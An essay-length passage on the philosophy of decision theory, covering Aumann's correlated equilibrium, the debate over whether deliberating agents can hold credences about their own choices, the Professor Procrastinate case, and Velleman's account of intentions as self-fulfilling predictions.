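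An ordinary opponent can't tell what you have decided, so you don't need to toss a coin. In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987), the game theorist Robert Aumann reinterprets the probability of 1/2 assigned to each side in matching pennies. Traditionally, it meant that rational players choose at random. On Aumann's interpretation, each player knows what he is going to do, and the 1/2 is the other player's credence about it. If a player can commit himself to a random device, Aumann counts that commitment as one more action.

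### The observer's view and the player's view

Aumann's interpretation depends on an unusual set of states, each of which specifies everything that any player might be uncertain about, including what every player does. The states in Savage's table, by contrast, leave out what the agent does. Each player's information, which includes their own action, narrows down which state is the actual one. Aumann also assumes that the players have a *common prior*, meaning that they would all assign the same probabilities to the states if they had no private information.

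One of his examples is the game of Chicken. We can think of it as two drivers, Ruth and Colin, who meet at a narrow bridge. Ruth's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Colin gives way | Colin pushes on |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth gives way | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Ruth pushes on | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the common prior gives a probability of 1/3 to each cell except the collision, which gets zero. Then the probability that Ruth will give way is 2/3. Now suppose that she has private information that leads her to give way, and that this is all it reveals about the state. Given that information, Colin is equally likely to give way or to push on, so her expected payoffs are

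giving way: 1/2 × 6 + 1/2 × 2 = 4

pushing on: 1/2 × 7 + 1/2 × 0 = 3.5

and she is right to give way. If her information leads her to push on, she is certain that Colin will give way, and pushing on gets her 7 instead of 6. Colin is in the same position. A pattern of play like this, in which nobody could do better by departing from the action that their information leads them to, is a *correlated equilibrium*. Each driver gets 5 on average. If they randomised independently, the equilibrium would give them only 4⅔.

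Aumann proves that if the players have a common prior, and in every state each maximises expected payoff given their information, then their actions form a correlated equilibrium. Unlike some arguments for equilibrium, his doesn't assume that the players know one another's strategies. Including actions in the states also lets the model represent what Colin believes about Ruth, which she has to think about to predict him.

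Aumann holds that Ruth is free to do as she likes, although the state of the world may now seem to force her to give way. He says the states describe the game from the point of view of an outside observer, who doesn't know what the players want. Ruth needs this view too, because Colin doesn't know what information she has, and she has to take his ignorance into account.

However, Ruth shouldn't use the observer's view to compare her options. When she worked out that pushing on was worth 3.5, she kept her credence that Colin would give way at 1/2. An observer who heard that she had pushed on would infer from the prior that Colin must have given way and that she had got 7. If she evaluated her options this way, pushing on would always look better (7 against 4), and if Colin did the same, they would crash. Aumann says a player is conditioning on the information that leads to her choice, not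 on the choice itself.

Levi objected to two of Aumann's assumptions. One is that everyone's rationality is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows that everyone is rational, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This implies that Ruth knows she will choose rationally. If she can work out that pushing on would be irrational, she is certain that she won't do it, and Levi thinks an act can't be an option for an agent who is certain not to do it. The only options left would be rational ones, and principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. In *Prediction, deliberation, and correlated equilibrium*, a chapter of his 1997 book *The Covenant of Reason*, Levi also discusses Kadane and Larkey's argument that no principle of rationality requires a player to believe that the *other* players are rational.

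The worry about Ruth's own rationality depends on Levi's restriction on options, which Rabinowicz calls controversial. If options are equally available, pushing on remains an option for her however certain she is that she won't do it. Rabinowicz also thinks that most of game theory would work with the weaker assumption that each player believes the *others* to be rational.

Levi also objects to the common prior, which gives Ruth a credence of 2/3 that she will give way. He accepts the exclusion thesis, the claim that an agent cannot rationally hold act credences while deliberating. He doesn't think holding them is always contradictory, but he calls them a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation. Ruth's two calculations seem to support him, since neither uses the 2/3.

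But she can't simply drop it and keep the rest of the model. As Rabinowicz points out, conditional probabilities running in both directions can determine the unconditional ones. Let *r* be the probability that Ruth gives way and *c* the probability that Colin does. Each driver gives way with probability 1/2 if the other does, and with certainty if the other pushes on. Therefore

r = c × 1/2 + (1 − c) × 1

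c = r × 1/2 + (1 − r) × 1

and the only solution is r = c = 2/3. If Ruth and Colin share a prior, and she knows what each of them would believe about the other, then she is committed to a credence about her own choice whether or not she has any use for it.

One can drop the common prior assumption, but Aumann shows that the theory then excludes very little. In one of his examples, whatever one player wins, the other loses, yet if their priors differ, both can be maximising expected payoff while each expects to win 3. Rabinowicz says he doesn't know whether results like Aumann's can hold without the assumption. Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, defend correlated equilibrium with a weaker version of it. They start from the principle that an agent's bets shouldn't guarantee someone else a profit, and extend it to the players as a group.

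## Whether a person can predict a choice while making it

The model of Chicken committed Ruth to a credence of 2/3 that she would give way, although she was still deciding whether to. Colin can hold that credence about her without difficulty, and so can Ruth herself on the day before the drive. According to the exclusion thesis, she can't rationally hold it while she is making the choice. Philosophers usually call the thesis by Levi's slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction", and it comes in two strengths:

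- **Weak form:** while deliberating, an agent isn't certain of any of her options that she will take it, or that she won't.
- **Strong form:** while deliberating, she has no credence at all that she will take any particular option.

The strong form goes back to Wolfgang Spohn's *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* (1977). Levi defended it in a 1989 essay, in *The Covenant of Reason*, and again in 2007. Spohn wrote that probably anyone would find it absurd to have subjective probabilities for things under one's own control. Hájek quotes this remark in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) and replies that he does not find it absurd.

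### Being certain of the choice

One obvious reason to accept the weak form is that once you are certain you will order the red wine, you seem to have nothing left to decide. Kapitan puts a version of this idea as the condition that a deliberator's beliefs mustn't settle what she will do. Levi requires only that each option be consistent with everything the agent is certain of, so she may be certain that she will take *one* of her options. He also holds that giving an option probability zero doesn't always rule it out, because if you must pick one of infinitely many equally likely alternatives, each has probability zero and you will still pick one.

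Levi's restriction on options goes further, since it would stop Ruth from considering an act she is certain not to do. Hájek objects that "available" has two senses here. If you are certain that you will order the red, ordering the white no longer fits your beliefs, but you are still able to order it. You can even keep comparing the two to check that the red is the better choice.

Rabinowicz, citing Erik Carlson, mentions a milder restriction that excludes an act only if the agent also believes she wouldn't do it even if she thought about it. You may be sure that you won't order the fish merely because you never look at the fish page, which gives you no reason to think you would reject it if you looked. So certainty may explain why people stop deliberating, but it doesn't reduce the number of things they can do.

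### The argument from betting

The strong form needs a different defence, because a credence of 0.7 leaves the choice open. Its best-known defence starts from how decision theorists measure credences. A bet is fair for you if you are equally willing to buy or sell it at a given price, and your *betting rate* is that price divided by the prize. Suppose 70 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Your betting rate for rain is then 0.7, and on this approach so is your credence.

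Now suppose that act A is worth 10 to you and act B is worth 8, so that you would ordinarily do A. A bookmaker offers you a bet that costs P and pays S if you do B. If you buy the bet and do B, you end up with 8 + S − P. That beats the 10 you would get from A at any price below S − 2. Compare this with a bet on rain, when your credence in rain is 0.6:

| Prize S | Price limit for the bet on B | Price ÷ prize | Price limit for the bet on rain | Price ÷ prize |
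|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.8 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 98 | 0.98 | 60 | 0.6 |

For rain, the ratio is always 0.6, and we can treat it as a measure of your confidence. For B, the ratio goes up with the prize. It would be odd to say that you are 60% confident of doing B when the prize is 5 and 98% confident when it is 100, and that both numbers describe the same state of mind. The price is really a measure of how large a bribe you need to switch from A to B. Spohn's argument is then:

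1. To have a credence in a proposition is to have a betting rate for it.
2. A betting rate stays the same whatever the size of the prize.
3. No such constant rate exists for a bet on an act you are now choosing.
4. So you have no credence that you will do the act.

Rabinowicz points out that the calculation assumes you are sure to do B once you have bought the bet. But buying a bet on B is not the same as deciding to do B. If you think you might buy the bet for 8 and then do A anyway, out of habit, you may sensibly refuse it. And if the argument relies on your certainty that you will do whatever has the highest expected utility, it conflicts with the weak form, at least when you can work out which act that is.

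He then repairs the argument. Even if you aren't sure what you would do, the offer of a large prize makes you more likely to do B. So the offer changes the credence it was supposed to measure. Rabinowicz accepts this and agrees that a deliberating agent has no betting rates for her options, but he rejects the first premise. A credence is how strongly someone believes something. Bets usually reveal it, but they can't when they change the belief.

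In an example that doesn't involve deliberation, Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If someone gave him a bet paying a million dollars for falling asleep, his confidence would drop sharply, because he can picture himself at five in the morning pounding his pillow. Nobody would conclude that, before he was given the bet, he had no opinion about whether he would sleep. This seems to me a decisive objection to treating credences and betting rates as the same thing.

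The repaired argument may also rule out credences about future choices, which few supporters of the thesis would accept. If someone offers you a large prize today for doing B next month, that also makes B more likely, so by the same reasoning you couldn't have a credence about next month's choice. One remedy is to imagine that you would forget the bet as soon as you bought it, so that it couldn't influence you next month. This doesn't help with a choice you are making now, because you have no time to forget. Rabinowicz grants that this preserves the difference between present and future acts, but only for people who define credences by bets.

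### Levi's version

Levi's betting argument is different, and produces a different number. Suppose the bookmaker offers a bet on A, the act you prefer. If you buy it and do A, you end up with 10 + S − P, which is at least 10 at any price up to the full prize. Your betting rate for A is therefore 1, whatever the prize. (With the rate of 0.6 for B when the prize is 5, the two rates add up to 1.6. Credences in two acts, exactly one of which you will do, have to add up to 1.)

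Levi argues that if this rate were also your credence, you would be certain of doing A. On his view of options, B would no longer be an option, so the rule "take the better act" would exclude nothing. The same would happen in every decision, which he calls "death to any non trivial account of rational choice". To avoid this, he denies that a deliberating agent has credences about her own acts that she can use to calculate expected values.

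Rabinowicz replies that Levi has shown only that you would accept a package of the bet and A. You might still refuse the bet by itself. A motorist stuck behind a slow lorry may be happy to swerve into the next lane and accelerate, but he wouldn't want to accelerate if he had any doubt that he would swerve. Levi answers that you control both parts of the package, so there is no room for such doubt. If the bet stands by itself, he says, you are treating A as something that may or may not happen to you, and you have stopped deliberating about it.

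Another objection to the argument, from Hájek, is that a rational person needn't be certain that she will choose rationally, since her evidence about her own rationality is never that good. Even if she were certain, she might not yet know which act is rational. She might be sure that she will take the cheaper of two insurance policies but need another hour's reading to find out which is cheaper. Levi could reply that an ideally rational agent would see the answer at once. But then, Hájek observes, her rationality would make deliberation unnecessary.

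### What bets can and can't measure

The strength of the betting arguments depends on what we mean by a credence. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, return to Frank Ramsey's 1926 method of measuring degrees of belief by the gambles a person would choose. Ramsey thought that we are in a sense betting all our lives, since anyone who goes to the station is betting that a train will run. Liu and Price compare his model to a row of switches, one for each gamble, which the agent can set to "accept" or "decline". The settings reveal her credences about things such as trains and coins.

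But the model cannot represent uncertainty about the switches themselves. Adding a gamble that pays out when the agent sets the third switch to "accept" only attaches a prize to that switch. So the strong form is true in Ramsey's model. Liu and Price add that it is trivial to build a model in which it is false. Suppose an agent carries a phone with a program that forecasts her choices, and we use the program's probabilities wherever she has none of her own. The combined model then contains act credences.

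Rabinowicz also looks for a bet that would measure act credences without disturbing them. You agree to a price and a prize for a bet on B, and then the other party decides whether you must buy the bet or sell it. If you knew you were buying, you would have a new motive to do B, and if you knew you were selling, you would have a new motive to avoid it. Since you have no idea which it will be, you have neither motive.

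Suppose your credence in B is 0.3 and the prize is 10. If the price is 4, buying the bet has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 − 4 = −1, and selling it has an expected value of +1. If the price is 3, both have an expected value of 0. A cautious agent, who looks at the worse of the two expectations, will accept the arrangement only when the price is 3, and dividing that price by the prize gives the right credence of 0.3. Rabinowicz concedes that people are hardly ever completely ignorant of what the other party will do, and that other rules for choosing under uncertainty, including Levi's, would give different results. The proposal has little practical use, but it connects act credences with a possible kind of betting.

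### The argument from uselessness

Spohn had a simpler argument, and Rabinowicz reports that Spohn himself thinks it is what makes the thesis so plausible. When your credence that you would take the ten-dollar bill fell from 0.9 to 0.1, the bill that might be counterfeit still scored 8 and the other still scored 5. The argument generalises from cases like this:

1. To rank her options, an agent considers what each would lead to and how much she would like the results.
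2. Her credence that she will take an option plays no part in this.
3. A model of decision should contain only the attitudes that show up in choices and preferences.
4. So it shouldn't contain act credences.

James Joyce, a causal decision theorist who opposes the strong form, agrees with a good deal of this. In a 2002 paper that Liu and Price discuss, he calls it a fallacy to conclude that you should do something because you are likely, or unlikely, to do it. Such reasoning would let a smoker justify her next cigarette on the grounds that she will probably smoke it. But Joyce thinks we can prevent the fallacy without banning act credences, as long as we don't use an act's probability to calculate its expected utility. He also thinks we need act credences to explain how decisions cause actions, partly because he thinks an intention involves a belief that makes itself true.

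Hájek rejects the second premise, and lists several jobs for act credences:

- Jeffrey's formula divides by the probability of the act.
- In causal decision theory, the weight on a hypothesis may depend on what the agent expects to do. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's credence that the box is full depended on whether she expected to one-box.
- In game theory, the usual definition of correlated equilibrium gives every player probabilities for her own acts. So does "trembling hand" equilibrium, in which each player has a tiny chance of doing something by mistake.
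- Some theories treat deliberation itself as a gradual change in act credences.
- Outside decision theory, a credence simply records how uncertain someone is, whatever she then does with it.

Some items on this list would not persuade Spohn. As Rabinowicz suggested, we can replace Jeffrey's ratio with conditional probabilities that don't need it. Spohn told Rabinowicz that decision theory was never meant to describe the process of deliberation, so theories of that process don't count against him. The causal example is harder to dismiss, because the credence affects the score the agent is trying to calculate. The last item also seems right. Hájek quotes Edward Elliott's comparison with wishes about things we can't control. Savage's calculation about taking an umbrella doesn't depend on whether you would like it to be sunny, but that doesn't mean you have no preference about the weather.

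Rabinowicz asks instead whether act credences, meaning credences about what you will choose, do any harm. He sees no reason to give up a credence that was well founded before you began to deliberate and merely plays no part while you deliberate. He thinks keeping it may save effort, since you could spend less time on unattractive options that you are unlikely to choose. This is reasonable up to a point, but it is a milder form of what the programmer did to the van. An option's low probability may be based on days when the roads were dry, and today they may be flooded.

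The uselessness argument gives a good reason for an agent not to infer that she should do something from the fact that she probably will. It gives much weaker reasons for thinking that she has no act credences.

### Arguments from agency

Other philosophers appeal directly to what it is like to make a choice. Huw Price held in a 2007 paper that, from her own point of view, an agent has no evidence about what she will choose. Hájek replies that there is usually plenty. If you have ordered red wine on nine of the last ten occasions, that is evidence, for you as much as for the waiter, that you will order it again. You also have evidence the waiter lacks, such as a slight inclination towards the red that you have just noticed. Price says elsewhere that the agent has a special authority about her own actions, which overrides any prediction. Hájek thinks this supports the opposite conclusion,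 because if anyone should refrain from having a credence about what she will choose, it is the people without that authority.

Jennie Louise (2009) considers an argument that deliberation and prediction presuppose incompatible things. When I deliberate, I take myself to be someone who can act for reasons. When I predict what I will do, I seem to treat myself as an object that outside causes move. Hájek answers that other people predict my choices without thinking of me in this way, often by putting themselves in my place and considering my reasons. I can do the same when I predict what I will eat next Tuesday, and he sees no reason why I couldn't also do it tonight.

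### Gaps in the agent's credences

Besides answering arguments for the strong form, Hájek argues that the strong form would cause serious trouble elsewhere, because it leaves a gap in the agent's credences whenever she deliberates. Suppose that in the afternoon your credence that you will have red wine at dinner is 1/2. At seven you start to deliberate, and at five past seven you decide on the red.

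The first objection is about the *sudden loss* of the credence. On the standard account, a rational agent changes her credences by conditionalisation, which means that when she learns something, her new credence in X is her old conditional credence in X given what she learned. If the strong form is true, your credence of 1/2 disappears at seven and a credence close to 1 appears at five past. But you didn't learn anything at seven that would justify having no credence at all.

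The view that you have no credence about a choice while deliberating also conflicts with the *Reflection principle*, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Under this principle, your credence in something now should equal the credence you expect to have in it later. If you know in the afternoon that you will be deliberating at seven, you have a credence now about what you will choose, but you expect to have none at seven. Your present credence therefore has no later credence to equal.

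The gaps would also spread to the *consequences* of the act. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and being sure that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Any credence that she will worry is then also a credence that he will go to Iraq. The link doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose his credence that she will worry is 0.9 given that he goes to Iraq, 0.2 given that he goes to Italy, and 0.41 overall. If *p* is his credence that he will go to Iraq, then

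0.9 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.41

and p has to be 0.3. So if he can't have a credence about where he will go, he can't have one about whether his wife will worry either.

Spohn and Levi accept that the gaps spread in this way. Levi uses the point against Newcomb's problem. He argues that an agent who has a credence about the predictor's guess and knows how reliable the predictor is thereby has a credence about her own choice. He concludes that the cases that divide causal from evidential decision theory aren't proper decision problems. That is a lot to conclude from the exclusion thesis, and people who find Newcomb's problem intelligible may take it as a reason to reject the thesis.

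Finally, Hájek considers the case of learning that the agent is yourself. Suppose you know a great deal about some person's tastes and options, and you are 80% confident that she will choose the red. Then you find out that she is you. It would be odd if your credence vanished at that moment. Or suppose you know that you are one of two people, but not which. To be sure of complying with the strong form, you would have to give up your credences about both people's choices, including the other person's.

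Hájek adds that we seem to compare probabilities while we deliberate. While choosing your wine, you can judge that you are more likely to have the red than to have the red followed by a glass of port, and that both are more likely than ordering a shot of petrol. If you can make those judgements, it is hard to see why assigning numerical probabilities should be a special problem.

Rabinowicz suggests that supporters of the thesis could soften the sudden loss of credence by supposing that the mind has separate parts for predicting and choosing. The credence would then survive, but the part that chooses would have no access to it. He also reports a sceptical comment from Howard Sobel that if someone interrupts our deliberation to ask what we think we will do, we find that we already have an opinion. Sobel thinks only someone defending a theory would say that the opinion had just formed.

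### Recalculating

Hájek calls the strong form the DARC thesis, for "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences". Liu and Price reply in *Heart of DARCness* (2019) that gaps of this kind are common and harmless. A satnav has no current route while it is recalculating, and an old-fashioned airport arrivals board displays no arrival time while its tiles are flipping. People also take time to revise their beliefs. Suppose Miss Marple was 75% confident at noon that the butler did it, but she came across important new evidence over lunch and is still thinking about it. A constable who reported that she is now 75% confident would mislead his inspector, and he has no better number to give.

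If we say that Marple has no credence while she is thinking, Hájek's objections apply to her as well. Her credence of 75% would lapse when she starts thinking, and she would form a new one at teatime. If she knew in the morning that she would have no credence that afternoon, a literal reading of the Reflection principle would have left her without one in the morning too. Her opinion on whether the butler will strike again would also be suspended. Liu and Price conclude that we shouldn't apply these principles so literally to people who need time to think, and that deliberation is just another case of updating.

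This makes the gaps seem less alarming, but it doesn't show that they exist. Marple may lock her door against the butler while she is thinking, and she surely still considers him a likelier murderer than someone she has no reason to suspect. It seems at least as natural to say that she has a provisional credence she doesn't trust very much. Liu and Price accept that she could be described this way, and that the old 75% might remain in her mind, marked as provisional. They regard this as a question about what we want to call a credence. They also acknowledge that a faster thinker would have shorter gaps, so updating alone gives no deep reason for the exclusion thesis.

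### Looking through the question

Their deeper reason is what philosophers call the *transparency* of first-person thought. If someone asks whether you believed yesterday that it would rain, you search your memory for evidence about your state of mind. If they ask whether you believe it is raining now, you look out of the window, and so answer a question about your belief by answering one about the weather. Liu and Price take this idea from Richard Moran, who distinguishes finding out what you think *theoretically*, by gathering evidence about yourself, from finding out *deliberatively*, by making up your mind.

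The same contrast applies to actions. Liu and Price describe a guest at a bed and breakfast whose landlady asks him each morning whether he will have toast, and whether he expects to order toast the next day. He answers the first question by deciding and the second by guessing, and his guesses are wrong all week. Exasperated, she asks whether he will have toast today, and whether he expects to order toast today. The second question now seems to repeat the first. While he is deciding whether to have toast, he has no separate way to predict what he will order.

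They respond the same way to Hájek's point that agents know more about themselves than other people do. The guest does have a special source of knowledge about his breakfast, because he can decide what it will be. But he gets that knowledge by deciding, and until he decides, he can't forecast his own decision as the landlady can.

How much of the dispute is then about words? Liu and Price say a great deal, and they single out three terms:

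- **Credence.** If the word covers a stored record of what the agent thought beforehand, she can obviously have act credences while she deliberates. If it covers only states that currently guide her, perhaps she can't.
- **Agent.** If we count a person and her phone as one agent, the phone's forecast is a credence of that agent. If an agent is whatever takes responsibility for the decision, the phone isn't part of her.
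- **Deliberation.** If it means a long process with several tentative decisions along the way, credences can appear after each one. If it means the act of making up one's mind at a single step, there is no room for them.

Liu and Price think Joyce's disagreement with Levi is essentially about terminology. Joyce, unlike Levi, holds that intentions involve a special kind of belief. But Joyce also says that a deliberating agent may legitimately ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do, and Liu and Price regard this as the important point on which both sides agree.

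They don't think *everything* is verbal, since they hold that someone taking responsibility for a choice necessarily leaves the theoretical question aside. I find this convincing as a claim about how to answer the landlady. If the guest replied that there was a 6/7 chance he would have toast, because he had eaten it on six of the last seven days, she would have to ask again. But he does remember the six days, and if he is honest he will admit that toast is likely. Transparency therefore supports the claim that you are not allowed to settle the matter by predicting it better than it supports the stronger claim that you have no credence about it.

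In *Deliberation and prediction* (2016), Vavova argues that deliberation changes the role that statistics about success and failure should play in a person's thinking. She borrows a case from Berislav Marušić about someone who is thinking of running a marathon and has kept only 30% of her past exercise resolutions. A second runner is reliable but has a 30% chance of winning a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both, but the first runner shouldn't think of her training as she would a lottery, because whether she trains is up to her. Vavova doesn't conclude that the first runner has no credence about what she will do, or that she should ignore the 30%. Such figures can help a person plan. For example, a smoker who knows how often people fail to quit can arrange support instead of relying on willpower.

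### Professor Procrastinate

The marathon runner decides today whether to sign up and will decide separately, on a hundred later mornings, whether to get out of bed. Her record of 30% is about those mornings. Supporters of the exclusion thesis, including Levi, generally accept that she can predict these later choices. Spohn came to accept this too, though he had earlier seemed inclined to extend the thesis to future acts. Ramsey remarked in 1929 that a person can treat her own future action as an intellectual problem by asking, "Shall I be able to keep it up?"

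Rabinowicz uses a small game to show that we sometimes have to make such predictions. You can stop at once, in which case you and another player get 9 each, or pass the move to her. She can stop, which gives you both 0, or pass the move back to you. You then choose between 0 each and 10 each. Obviously you should choose 10. But if you are sure that she will pass, passing the first move is worthwhile only if your credence that you *will* choose 10 is above 0.9.

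Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter introduced the best-known example of this kind in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time. If he accepted, he could write the review, but he wouldn't, because he would keep putting it off. Suppose a review by him would be worth 10, a review by the editor's second choice 6, and no review 0.

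*Actualists* say we should judge an option by what would actually happen if the agent took it. If Procrastinate accepts, there will be no review, and if he declines, there will be a decent one, so he should decline. *Possibilists* say the agent should do his part in the best course of action he is able to carry out. Procrastinate is able to accept and then write the review, so he should accept.

Both verdicts have awkward consequences. The possibilist advises him to do something that will lead to the worst result, and the author whose book goes unreviewed may not care that a better outcome was possible. The actualist seems to excuse him from a duty because he is lazy, when a more diligent colleague in the same position would have to accept. Jackson and Pargetter, who defend actualism, also say that he ought to accept-and-write, although he ought not to accept. The first claim evaluates the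 whole course of action and the second evaluates only its first step, so they don't contradict each other.

When the editor's letter arrives, Procrastinate can accept or decline, but he can't yet settle whether he will write the review unless he has some way to bind himself. For this decision, he therefore has to predict his later conduct. If his credence that he would write the review given that he accepts is 0.3, accepting is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3. Declining is worth 6, so he should decline. He should accept only if that credence is above 0.6.

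This calculation is compatible even with the strong form of the exclusion thesis, because it uses only a *conditional* credence that he will write if he accepts, and doesn't require a credence that he will accept. But present and later choices can't always be separated so clearly. Hájek imagines choosing between pizza and Chinese food on a Tuesday, and being sure that he will choose the same thing next Tuesday for the same reasons. Any credence he has about next week's choice is then also a credence about tonight's.

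Some people think Procrastinate should not reason from a prediction about himself at all. Stephen White defends the practice in *Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2021). He argues that imperfect agents have a responsibility to manage themselves, which involves allowing for the ways they are liable to go wrong. But he sees some truth in the complaint that a person who reasons like this is evading responsibility, and he thinks this truth limits the kinds of reasons such predictions can give.

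Procrastinate's case shows where such limits might fall. His record is a reason to look for other options. If a colleague agreed to collect a draft from him every Friday, and this raised his credence that he would finish to 0.8, accepting would be worth 8 and he should accept. But his record doesn't excuse him from writing the review. If he declines, he can't truthfully tell the editor that he was unable to write it. If he accepts, and finds himself at his desk one evening with the book open and nothing else to do, writing has become a present option. Writing is then worth 10 and not writing is worth 0, and the fact that he probably won't write gives him no reason not to.

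## Predictions about a choice that make themselves true

Procrastinate's poor record gives him no reason to leave the review unwritten. But a prediction can change what he does without being a reason for doing it. Suppose he opens the book and thinks, "I'm going to write this tonight." He would feel foolish if he then watched television all evening, and that is just enough to get him started. If he had thought, "I'll never get it done tonight," he would have given up, and that prediction would have come true too. Both are *self-fulfilling predictions*, which come true because somebody made or believed them.

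### Intentions as predictions

David Velleman thinks that intentions in general work like self-fulfilling predictions. He set out this theory in the book *Practical Reflection* (1989) and the paper *Epistemic freedom* (1989). Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, explains it with the example of Tamsin, who is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading and is somewhat inclined to do each. According to Velleman, she also has a standing desire, perhaps an unconscious one, to know what she is doing as she begins to do it. She can satisfy this desire by doing what she expects to do, so expecting to go to bed gives her an extra motive to go.

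Suppose that bed attracts her with a strength of 5 and reading with a strength of 6, and that the desire to do what she expects adds 2:

| What Tamsin expects | Motive for bed | Motive for reading | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| She will go to bed | 5 + 2 = 7 | 6 | Goes to bed |
| She will stay up | 5 | 6 + 2 = 8 | Stays up |

Velleman says that her intention to go to bed is simply the belief that she will, as long as she knows that the belief will make itself true. He calls her position *epistemic freedom*, meaning that she can make any one of several conflicting predictions and be right.

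This freedom has limits. If Tamsin can't get out of her armchair, she won't go to bed whatever she believes. And if reading attracted her with a strength of 8, she would stay up even if she expected to go to bed, because bed would attract her with a strength of only 7. Her belief would then make no difference to what she did. Fernandes points out that, oddly, this means people can't decide to do what they are already very strongly motivated to do. Velleman accepts this consequence.

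Velleman thinks that even complete evidence about what Tamsin will do leaves her free in this sense. He adapts an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a doctor tells a patient where the nurse will take him, and the nurse treats the statement as an instruction. The doctor might have conclusive evidence about where the patient will end up, but part of that evidence is that the nurse will do as the doctor says. So the doctor would be right whichever reasonable destination he named.

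None of this requires the laws of nature to leave anything open. Velleman, quoted in Holton's lecture notes *Free Will XV*, distinguishes two ways the future might be open. It is *causally* open if the present and the laws don't settle what will happen, and *epistemically* open if they don't settle what we have to say about the future to be right. Velleman suggests that we feel free because our future is epistemically open and we mistake this for causal openness.

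### Joyce's use of the idea

James Joyce uses a version of this idea to defend act credences against the exclusion thesis. In the 2002 paper that Liu and Price discuss, he raises a difficulty for his own view. An agent who changes her mind goes from being certain that she has decided against an act to being certain that she has decided on it, perhaps without learning anything in between. We would call her irrational if she changed her opinion about the weather like this. Joyce answers that beliefs about one's own decisions are self-fulfilling, so an agent gains evidence for such a belief by forming it, and she has more evidence as she becomes more confident.

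Jenann Ismael holds a view similar to Joyce's. Velleman thinks Tamsin's belief is about what she will *do*, and that it causes her to do it. Joyce and Ismael think the belief is about what she *decides*, and that forming it is the same thing as deciding, much as saying "I promise" is promising. Joyce adds that Tamsin must believe that her decision will cause the act.

On Joyce's account, Tamsin's act credences change gradually as she deliberates. While bed and the book seem equally attractive, she is equally confident of deciding on either. Then she remembers her six o'clock train, so bed looks better and she grows more confident that she will decide on it. When she becomes certain that she will, she has decided. Joyce admits that this would be wishful thinking if Tamsin's beliefs didn't make themselves true.

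Joyce says that a deliberating agent may ignore evidence about what she is likely to do, because her beliefs about her choice are self-fulfilling. This applies only to the choice she is making now, so Procrastinate can't dismiss his record on these grounds when the editor's letter arrives. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce (2007) applies the idea to Newcomb's problem. He argues that an agent can create evidence about her act that outweighs earlier correlations between acts and states. He is responding to Jeffrey, who argued that agents facing the problem can't see themselves as making free choices. Joyce thinks that they can, and that the problem counts against evidential decision theory.

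Joyce's act credences are unusual beliefs because they have to both match the world and make the world match them. In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe distinguished states that are supposed to do the first, such as beliefs, from states that are supposed to do the second, such as intentions. Liu and Price think we can make room for act credences either by saying that some beliefs don't need prior evidence or by counting the evidence that a belief creates as evidence for it. They think that either way, the result differs very little from Ramsey's view, on which an intention isn't a belief but gives the agent evidence about what she will do.

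### Before the belief has any evidence

Suppose that once Tamsin believes she is going to bed, she will have good evidence that she is. She doesn't have that evidence before she forms the belief. Fernandes, following Paul Grice, Rae Langton and Kieran Setiya, argues that this is a serious gap, because only the evidence someone already has can justify her in forming a belief, not the evidence she would have after forming it.

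Fernandes illustrates this with Tamsin's son Carlo, who is wondering what Santa will bring him. He has noticed in earlier years that when he comes to believe he will get a particular toy, such as a bear, he gets it. His mother finds out what he expects and buys it. Within reason, any belief he forms about his present will be true, and he has good evidence of this. But it would be strange to say he is therefore justified in believing he will get a bear. Fernandes thinks this would be strange even if Carlo knew what his mother was doing.

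Antill (2018), in *Epistemic freedom revisited*, locates the error more precisely, by separating the aim of *acquiring a true belief* from the aim of *believing what is true*. These rarely come apart. If you can show that a belief in rain would be true, you have shown that it is raining. But suppose an eccentric millionaire will make you a millionaire if you believe that you will be one, and that you have no other way of becoming rich. Then you know two things:

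- If you believe that you will be a millionaire, you will be one.
- If you believe that you won't be a millionaire, you won't be one.

You can work out from these that you will be right whichever belief you form, but not whether you will be a millionaire. If believing something requires grounds for thinking that *it* is true, you have no such grounds for either belief.

This seems right, and it leaves Velleman with only a few ways to reply. One is to say that an agent with equally good reasons for two contrary beliefs may pick either. Many philosophers would say that she has to suspend judgement, but *Doxastic Permissiveness and the Promise of Truth* argues that there is a case in which she doesn't. Even so, permission to pick either belief wouldn't give Tamsin a reason to pick one over the other.

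One of Velleman's critics offers his side a better reply. In *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, Antill (2016) distinguishes two kinds of reason for a belief other than evidence: *pragmatic* reasons, which show that having the belief would be useful, and *optimistic* reasons, which show that it would be good if the belief were true. Antill rejects pragmatic reasons. But he argues that when the facts depend on what we believe, we can use optimistic reasons to decide what is to be true, and that this reliably leads to true beliefs. Tamsin can reason that she is tired and has an early train, that going to bed would therefore be better, and so that she will go to bed.

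This deals with the problem of timing, because Tamsin has her reasons before she forms the belief. It also makes Carlo's case look different. Once he knows about his mother, he can reason that a bear would be more fun than a train set, so he'll have the bear. That now sounds like an unusual way of choosing a present rather than wishful thinking.

But the reply creates a problem for Velleman. Tamsin's belief now rests on her reasons for going to bed, which are the reasons anyone would give for *deciding* to go. The fact that any prediction she made would come true explains why she can rely on her conclusion, but not how she reached it.

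### Freedom and the feeling of freedom

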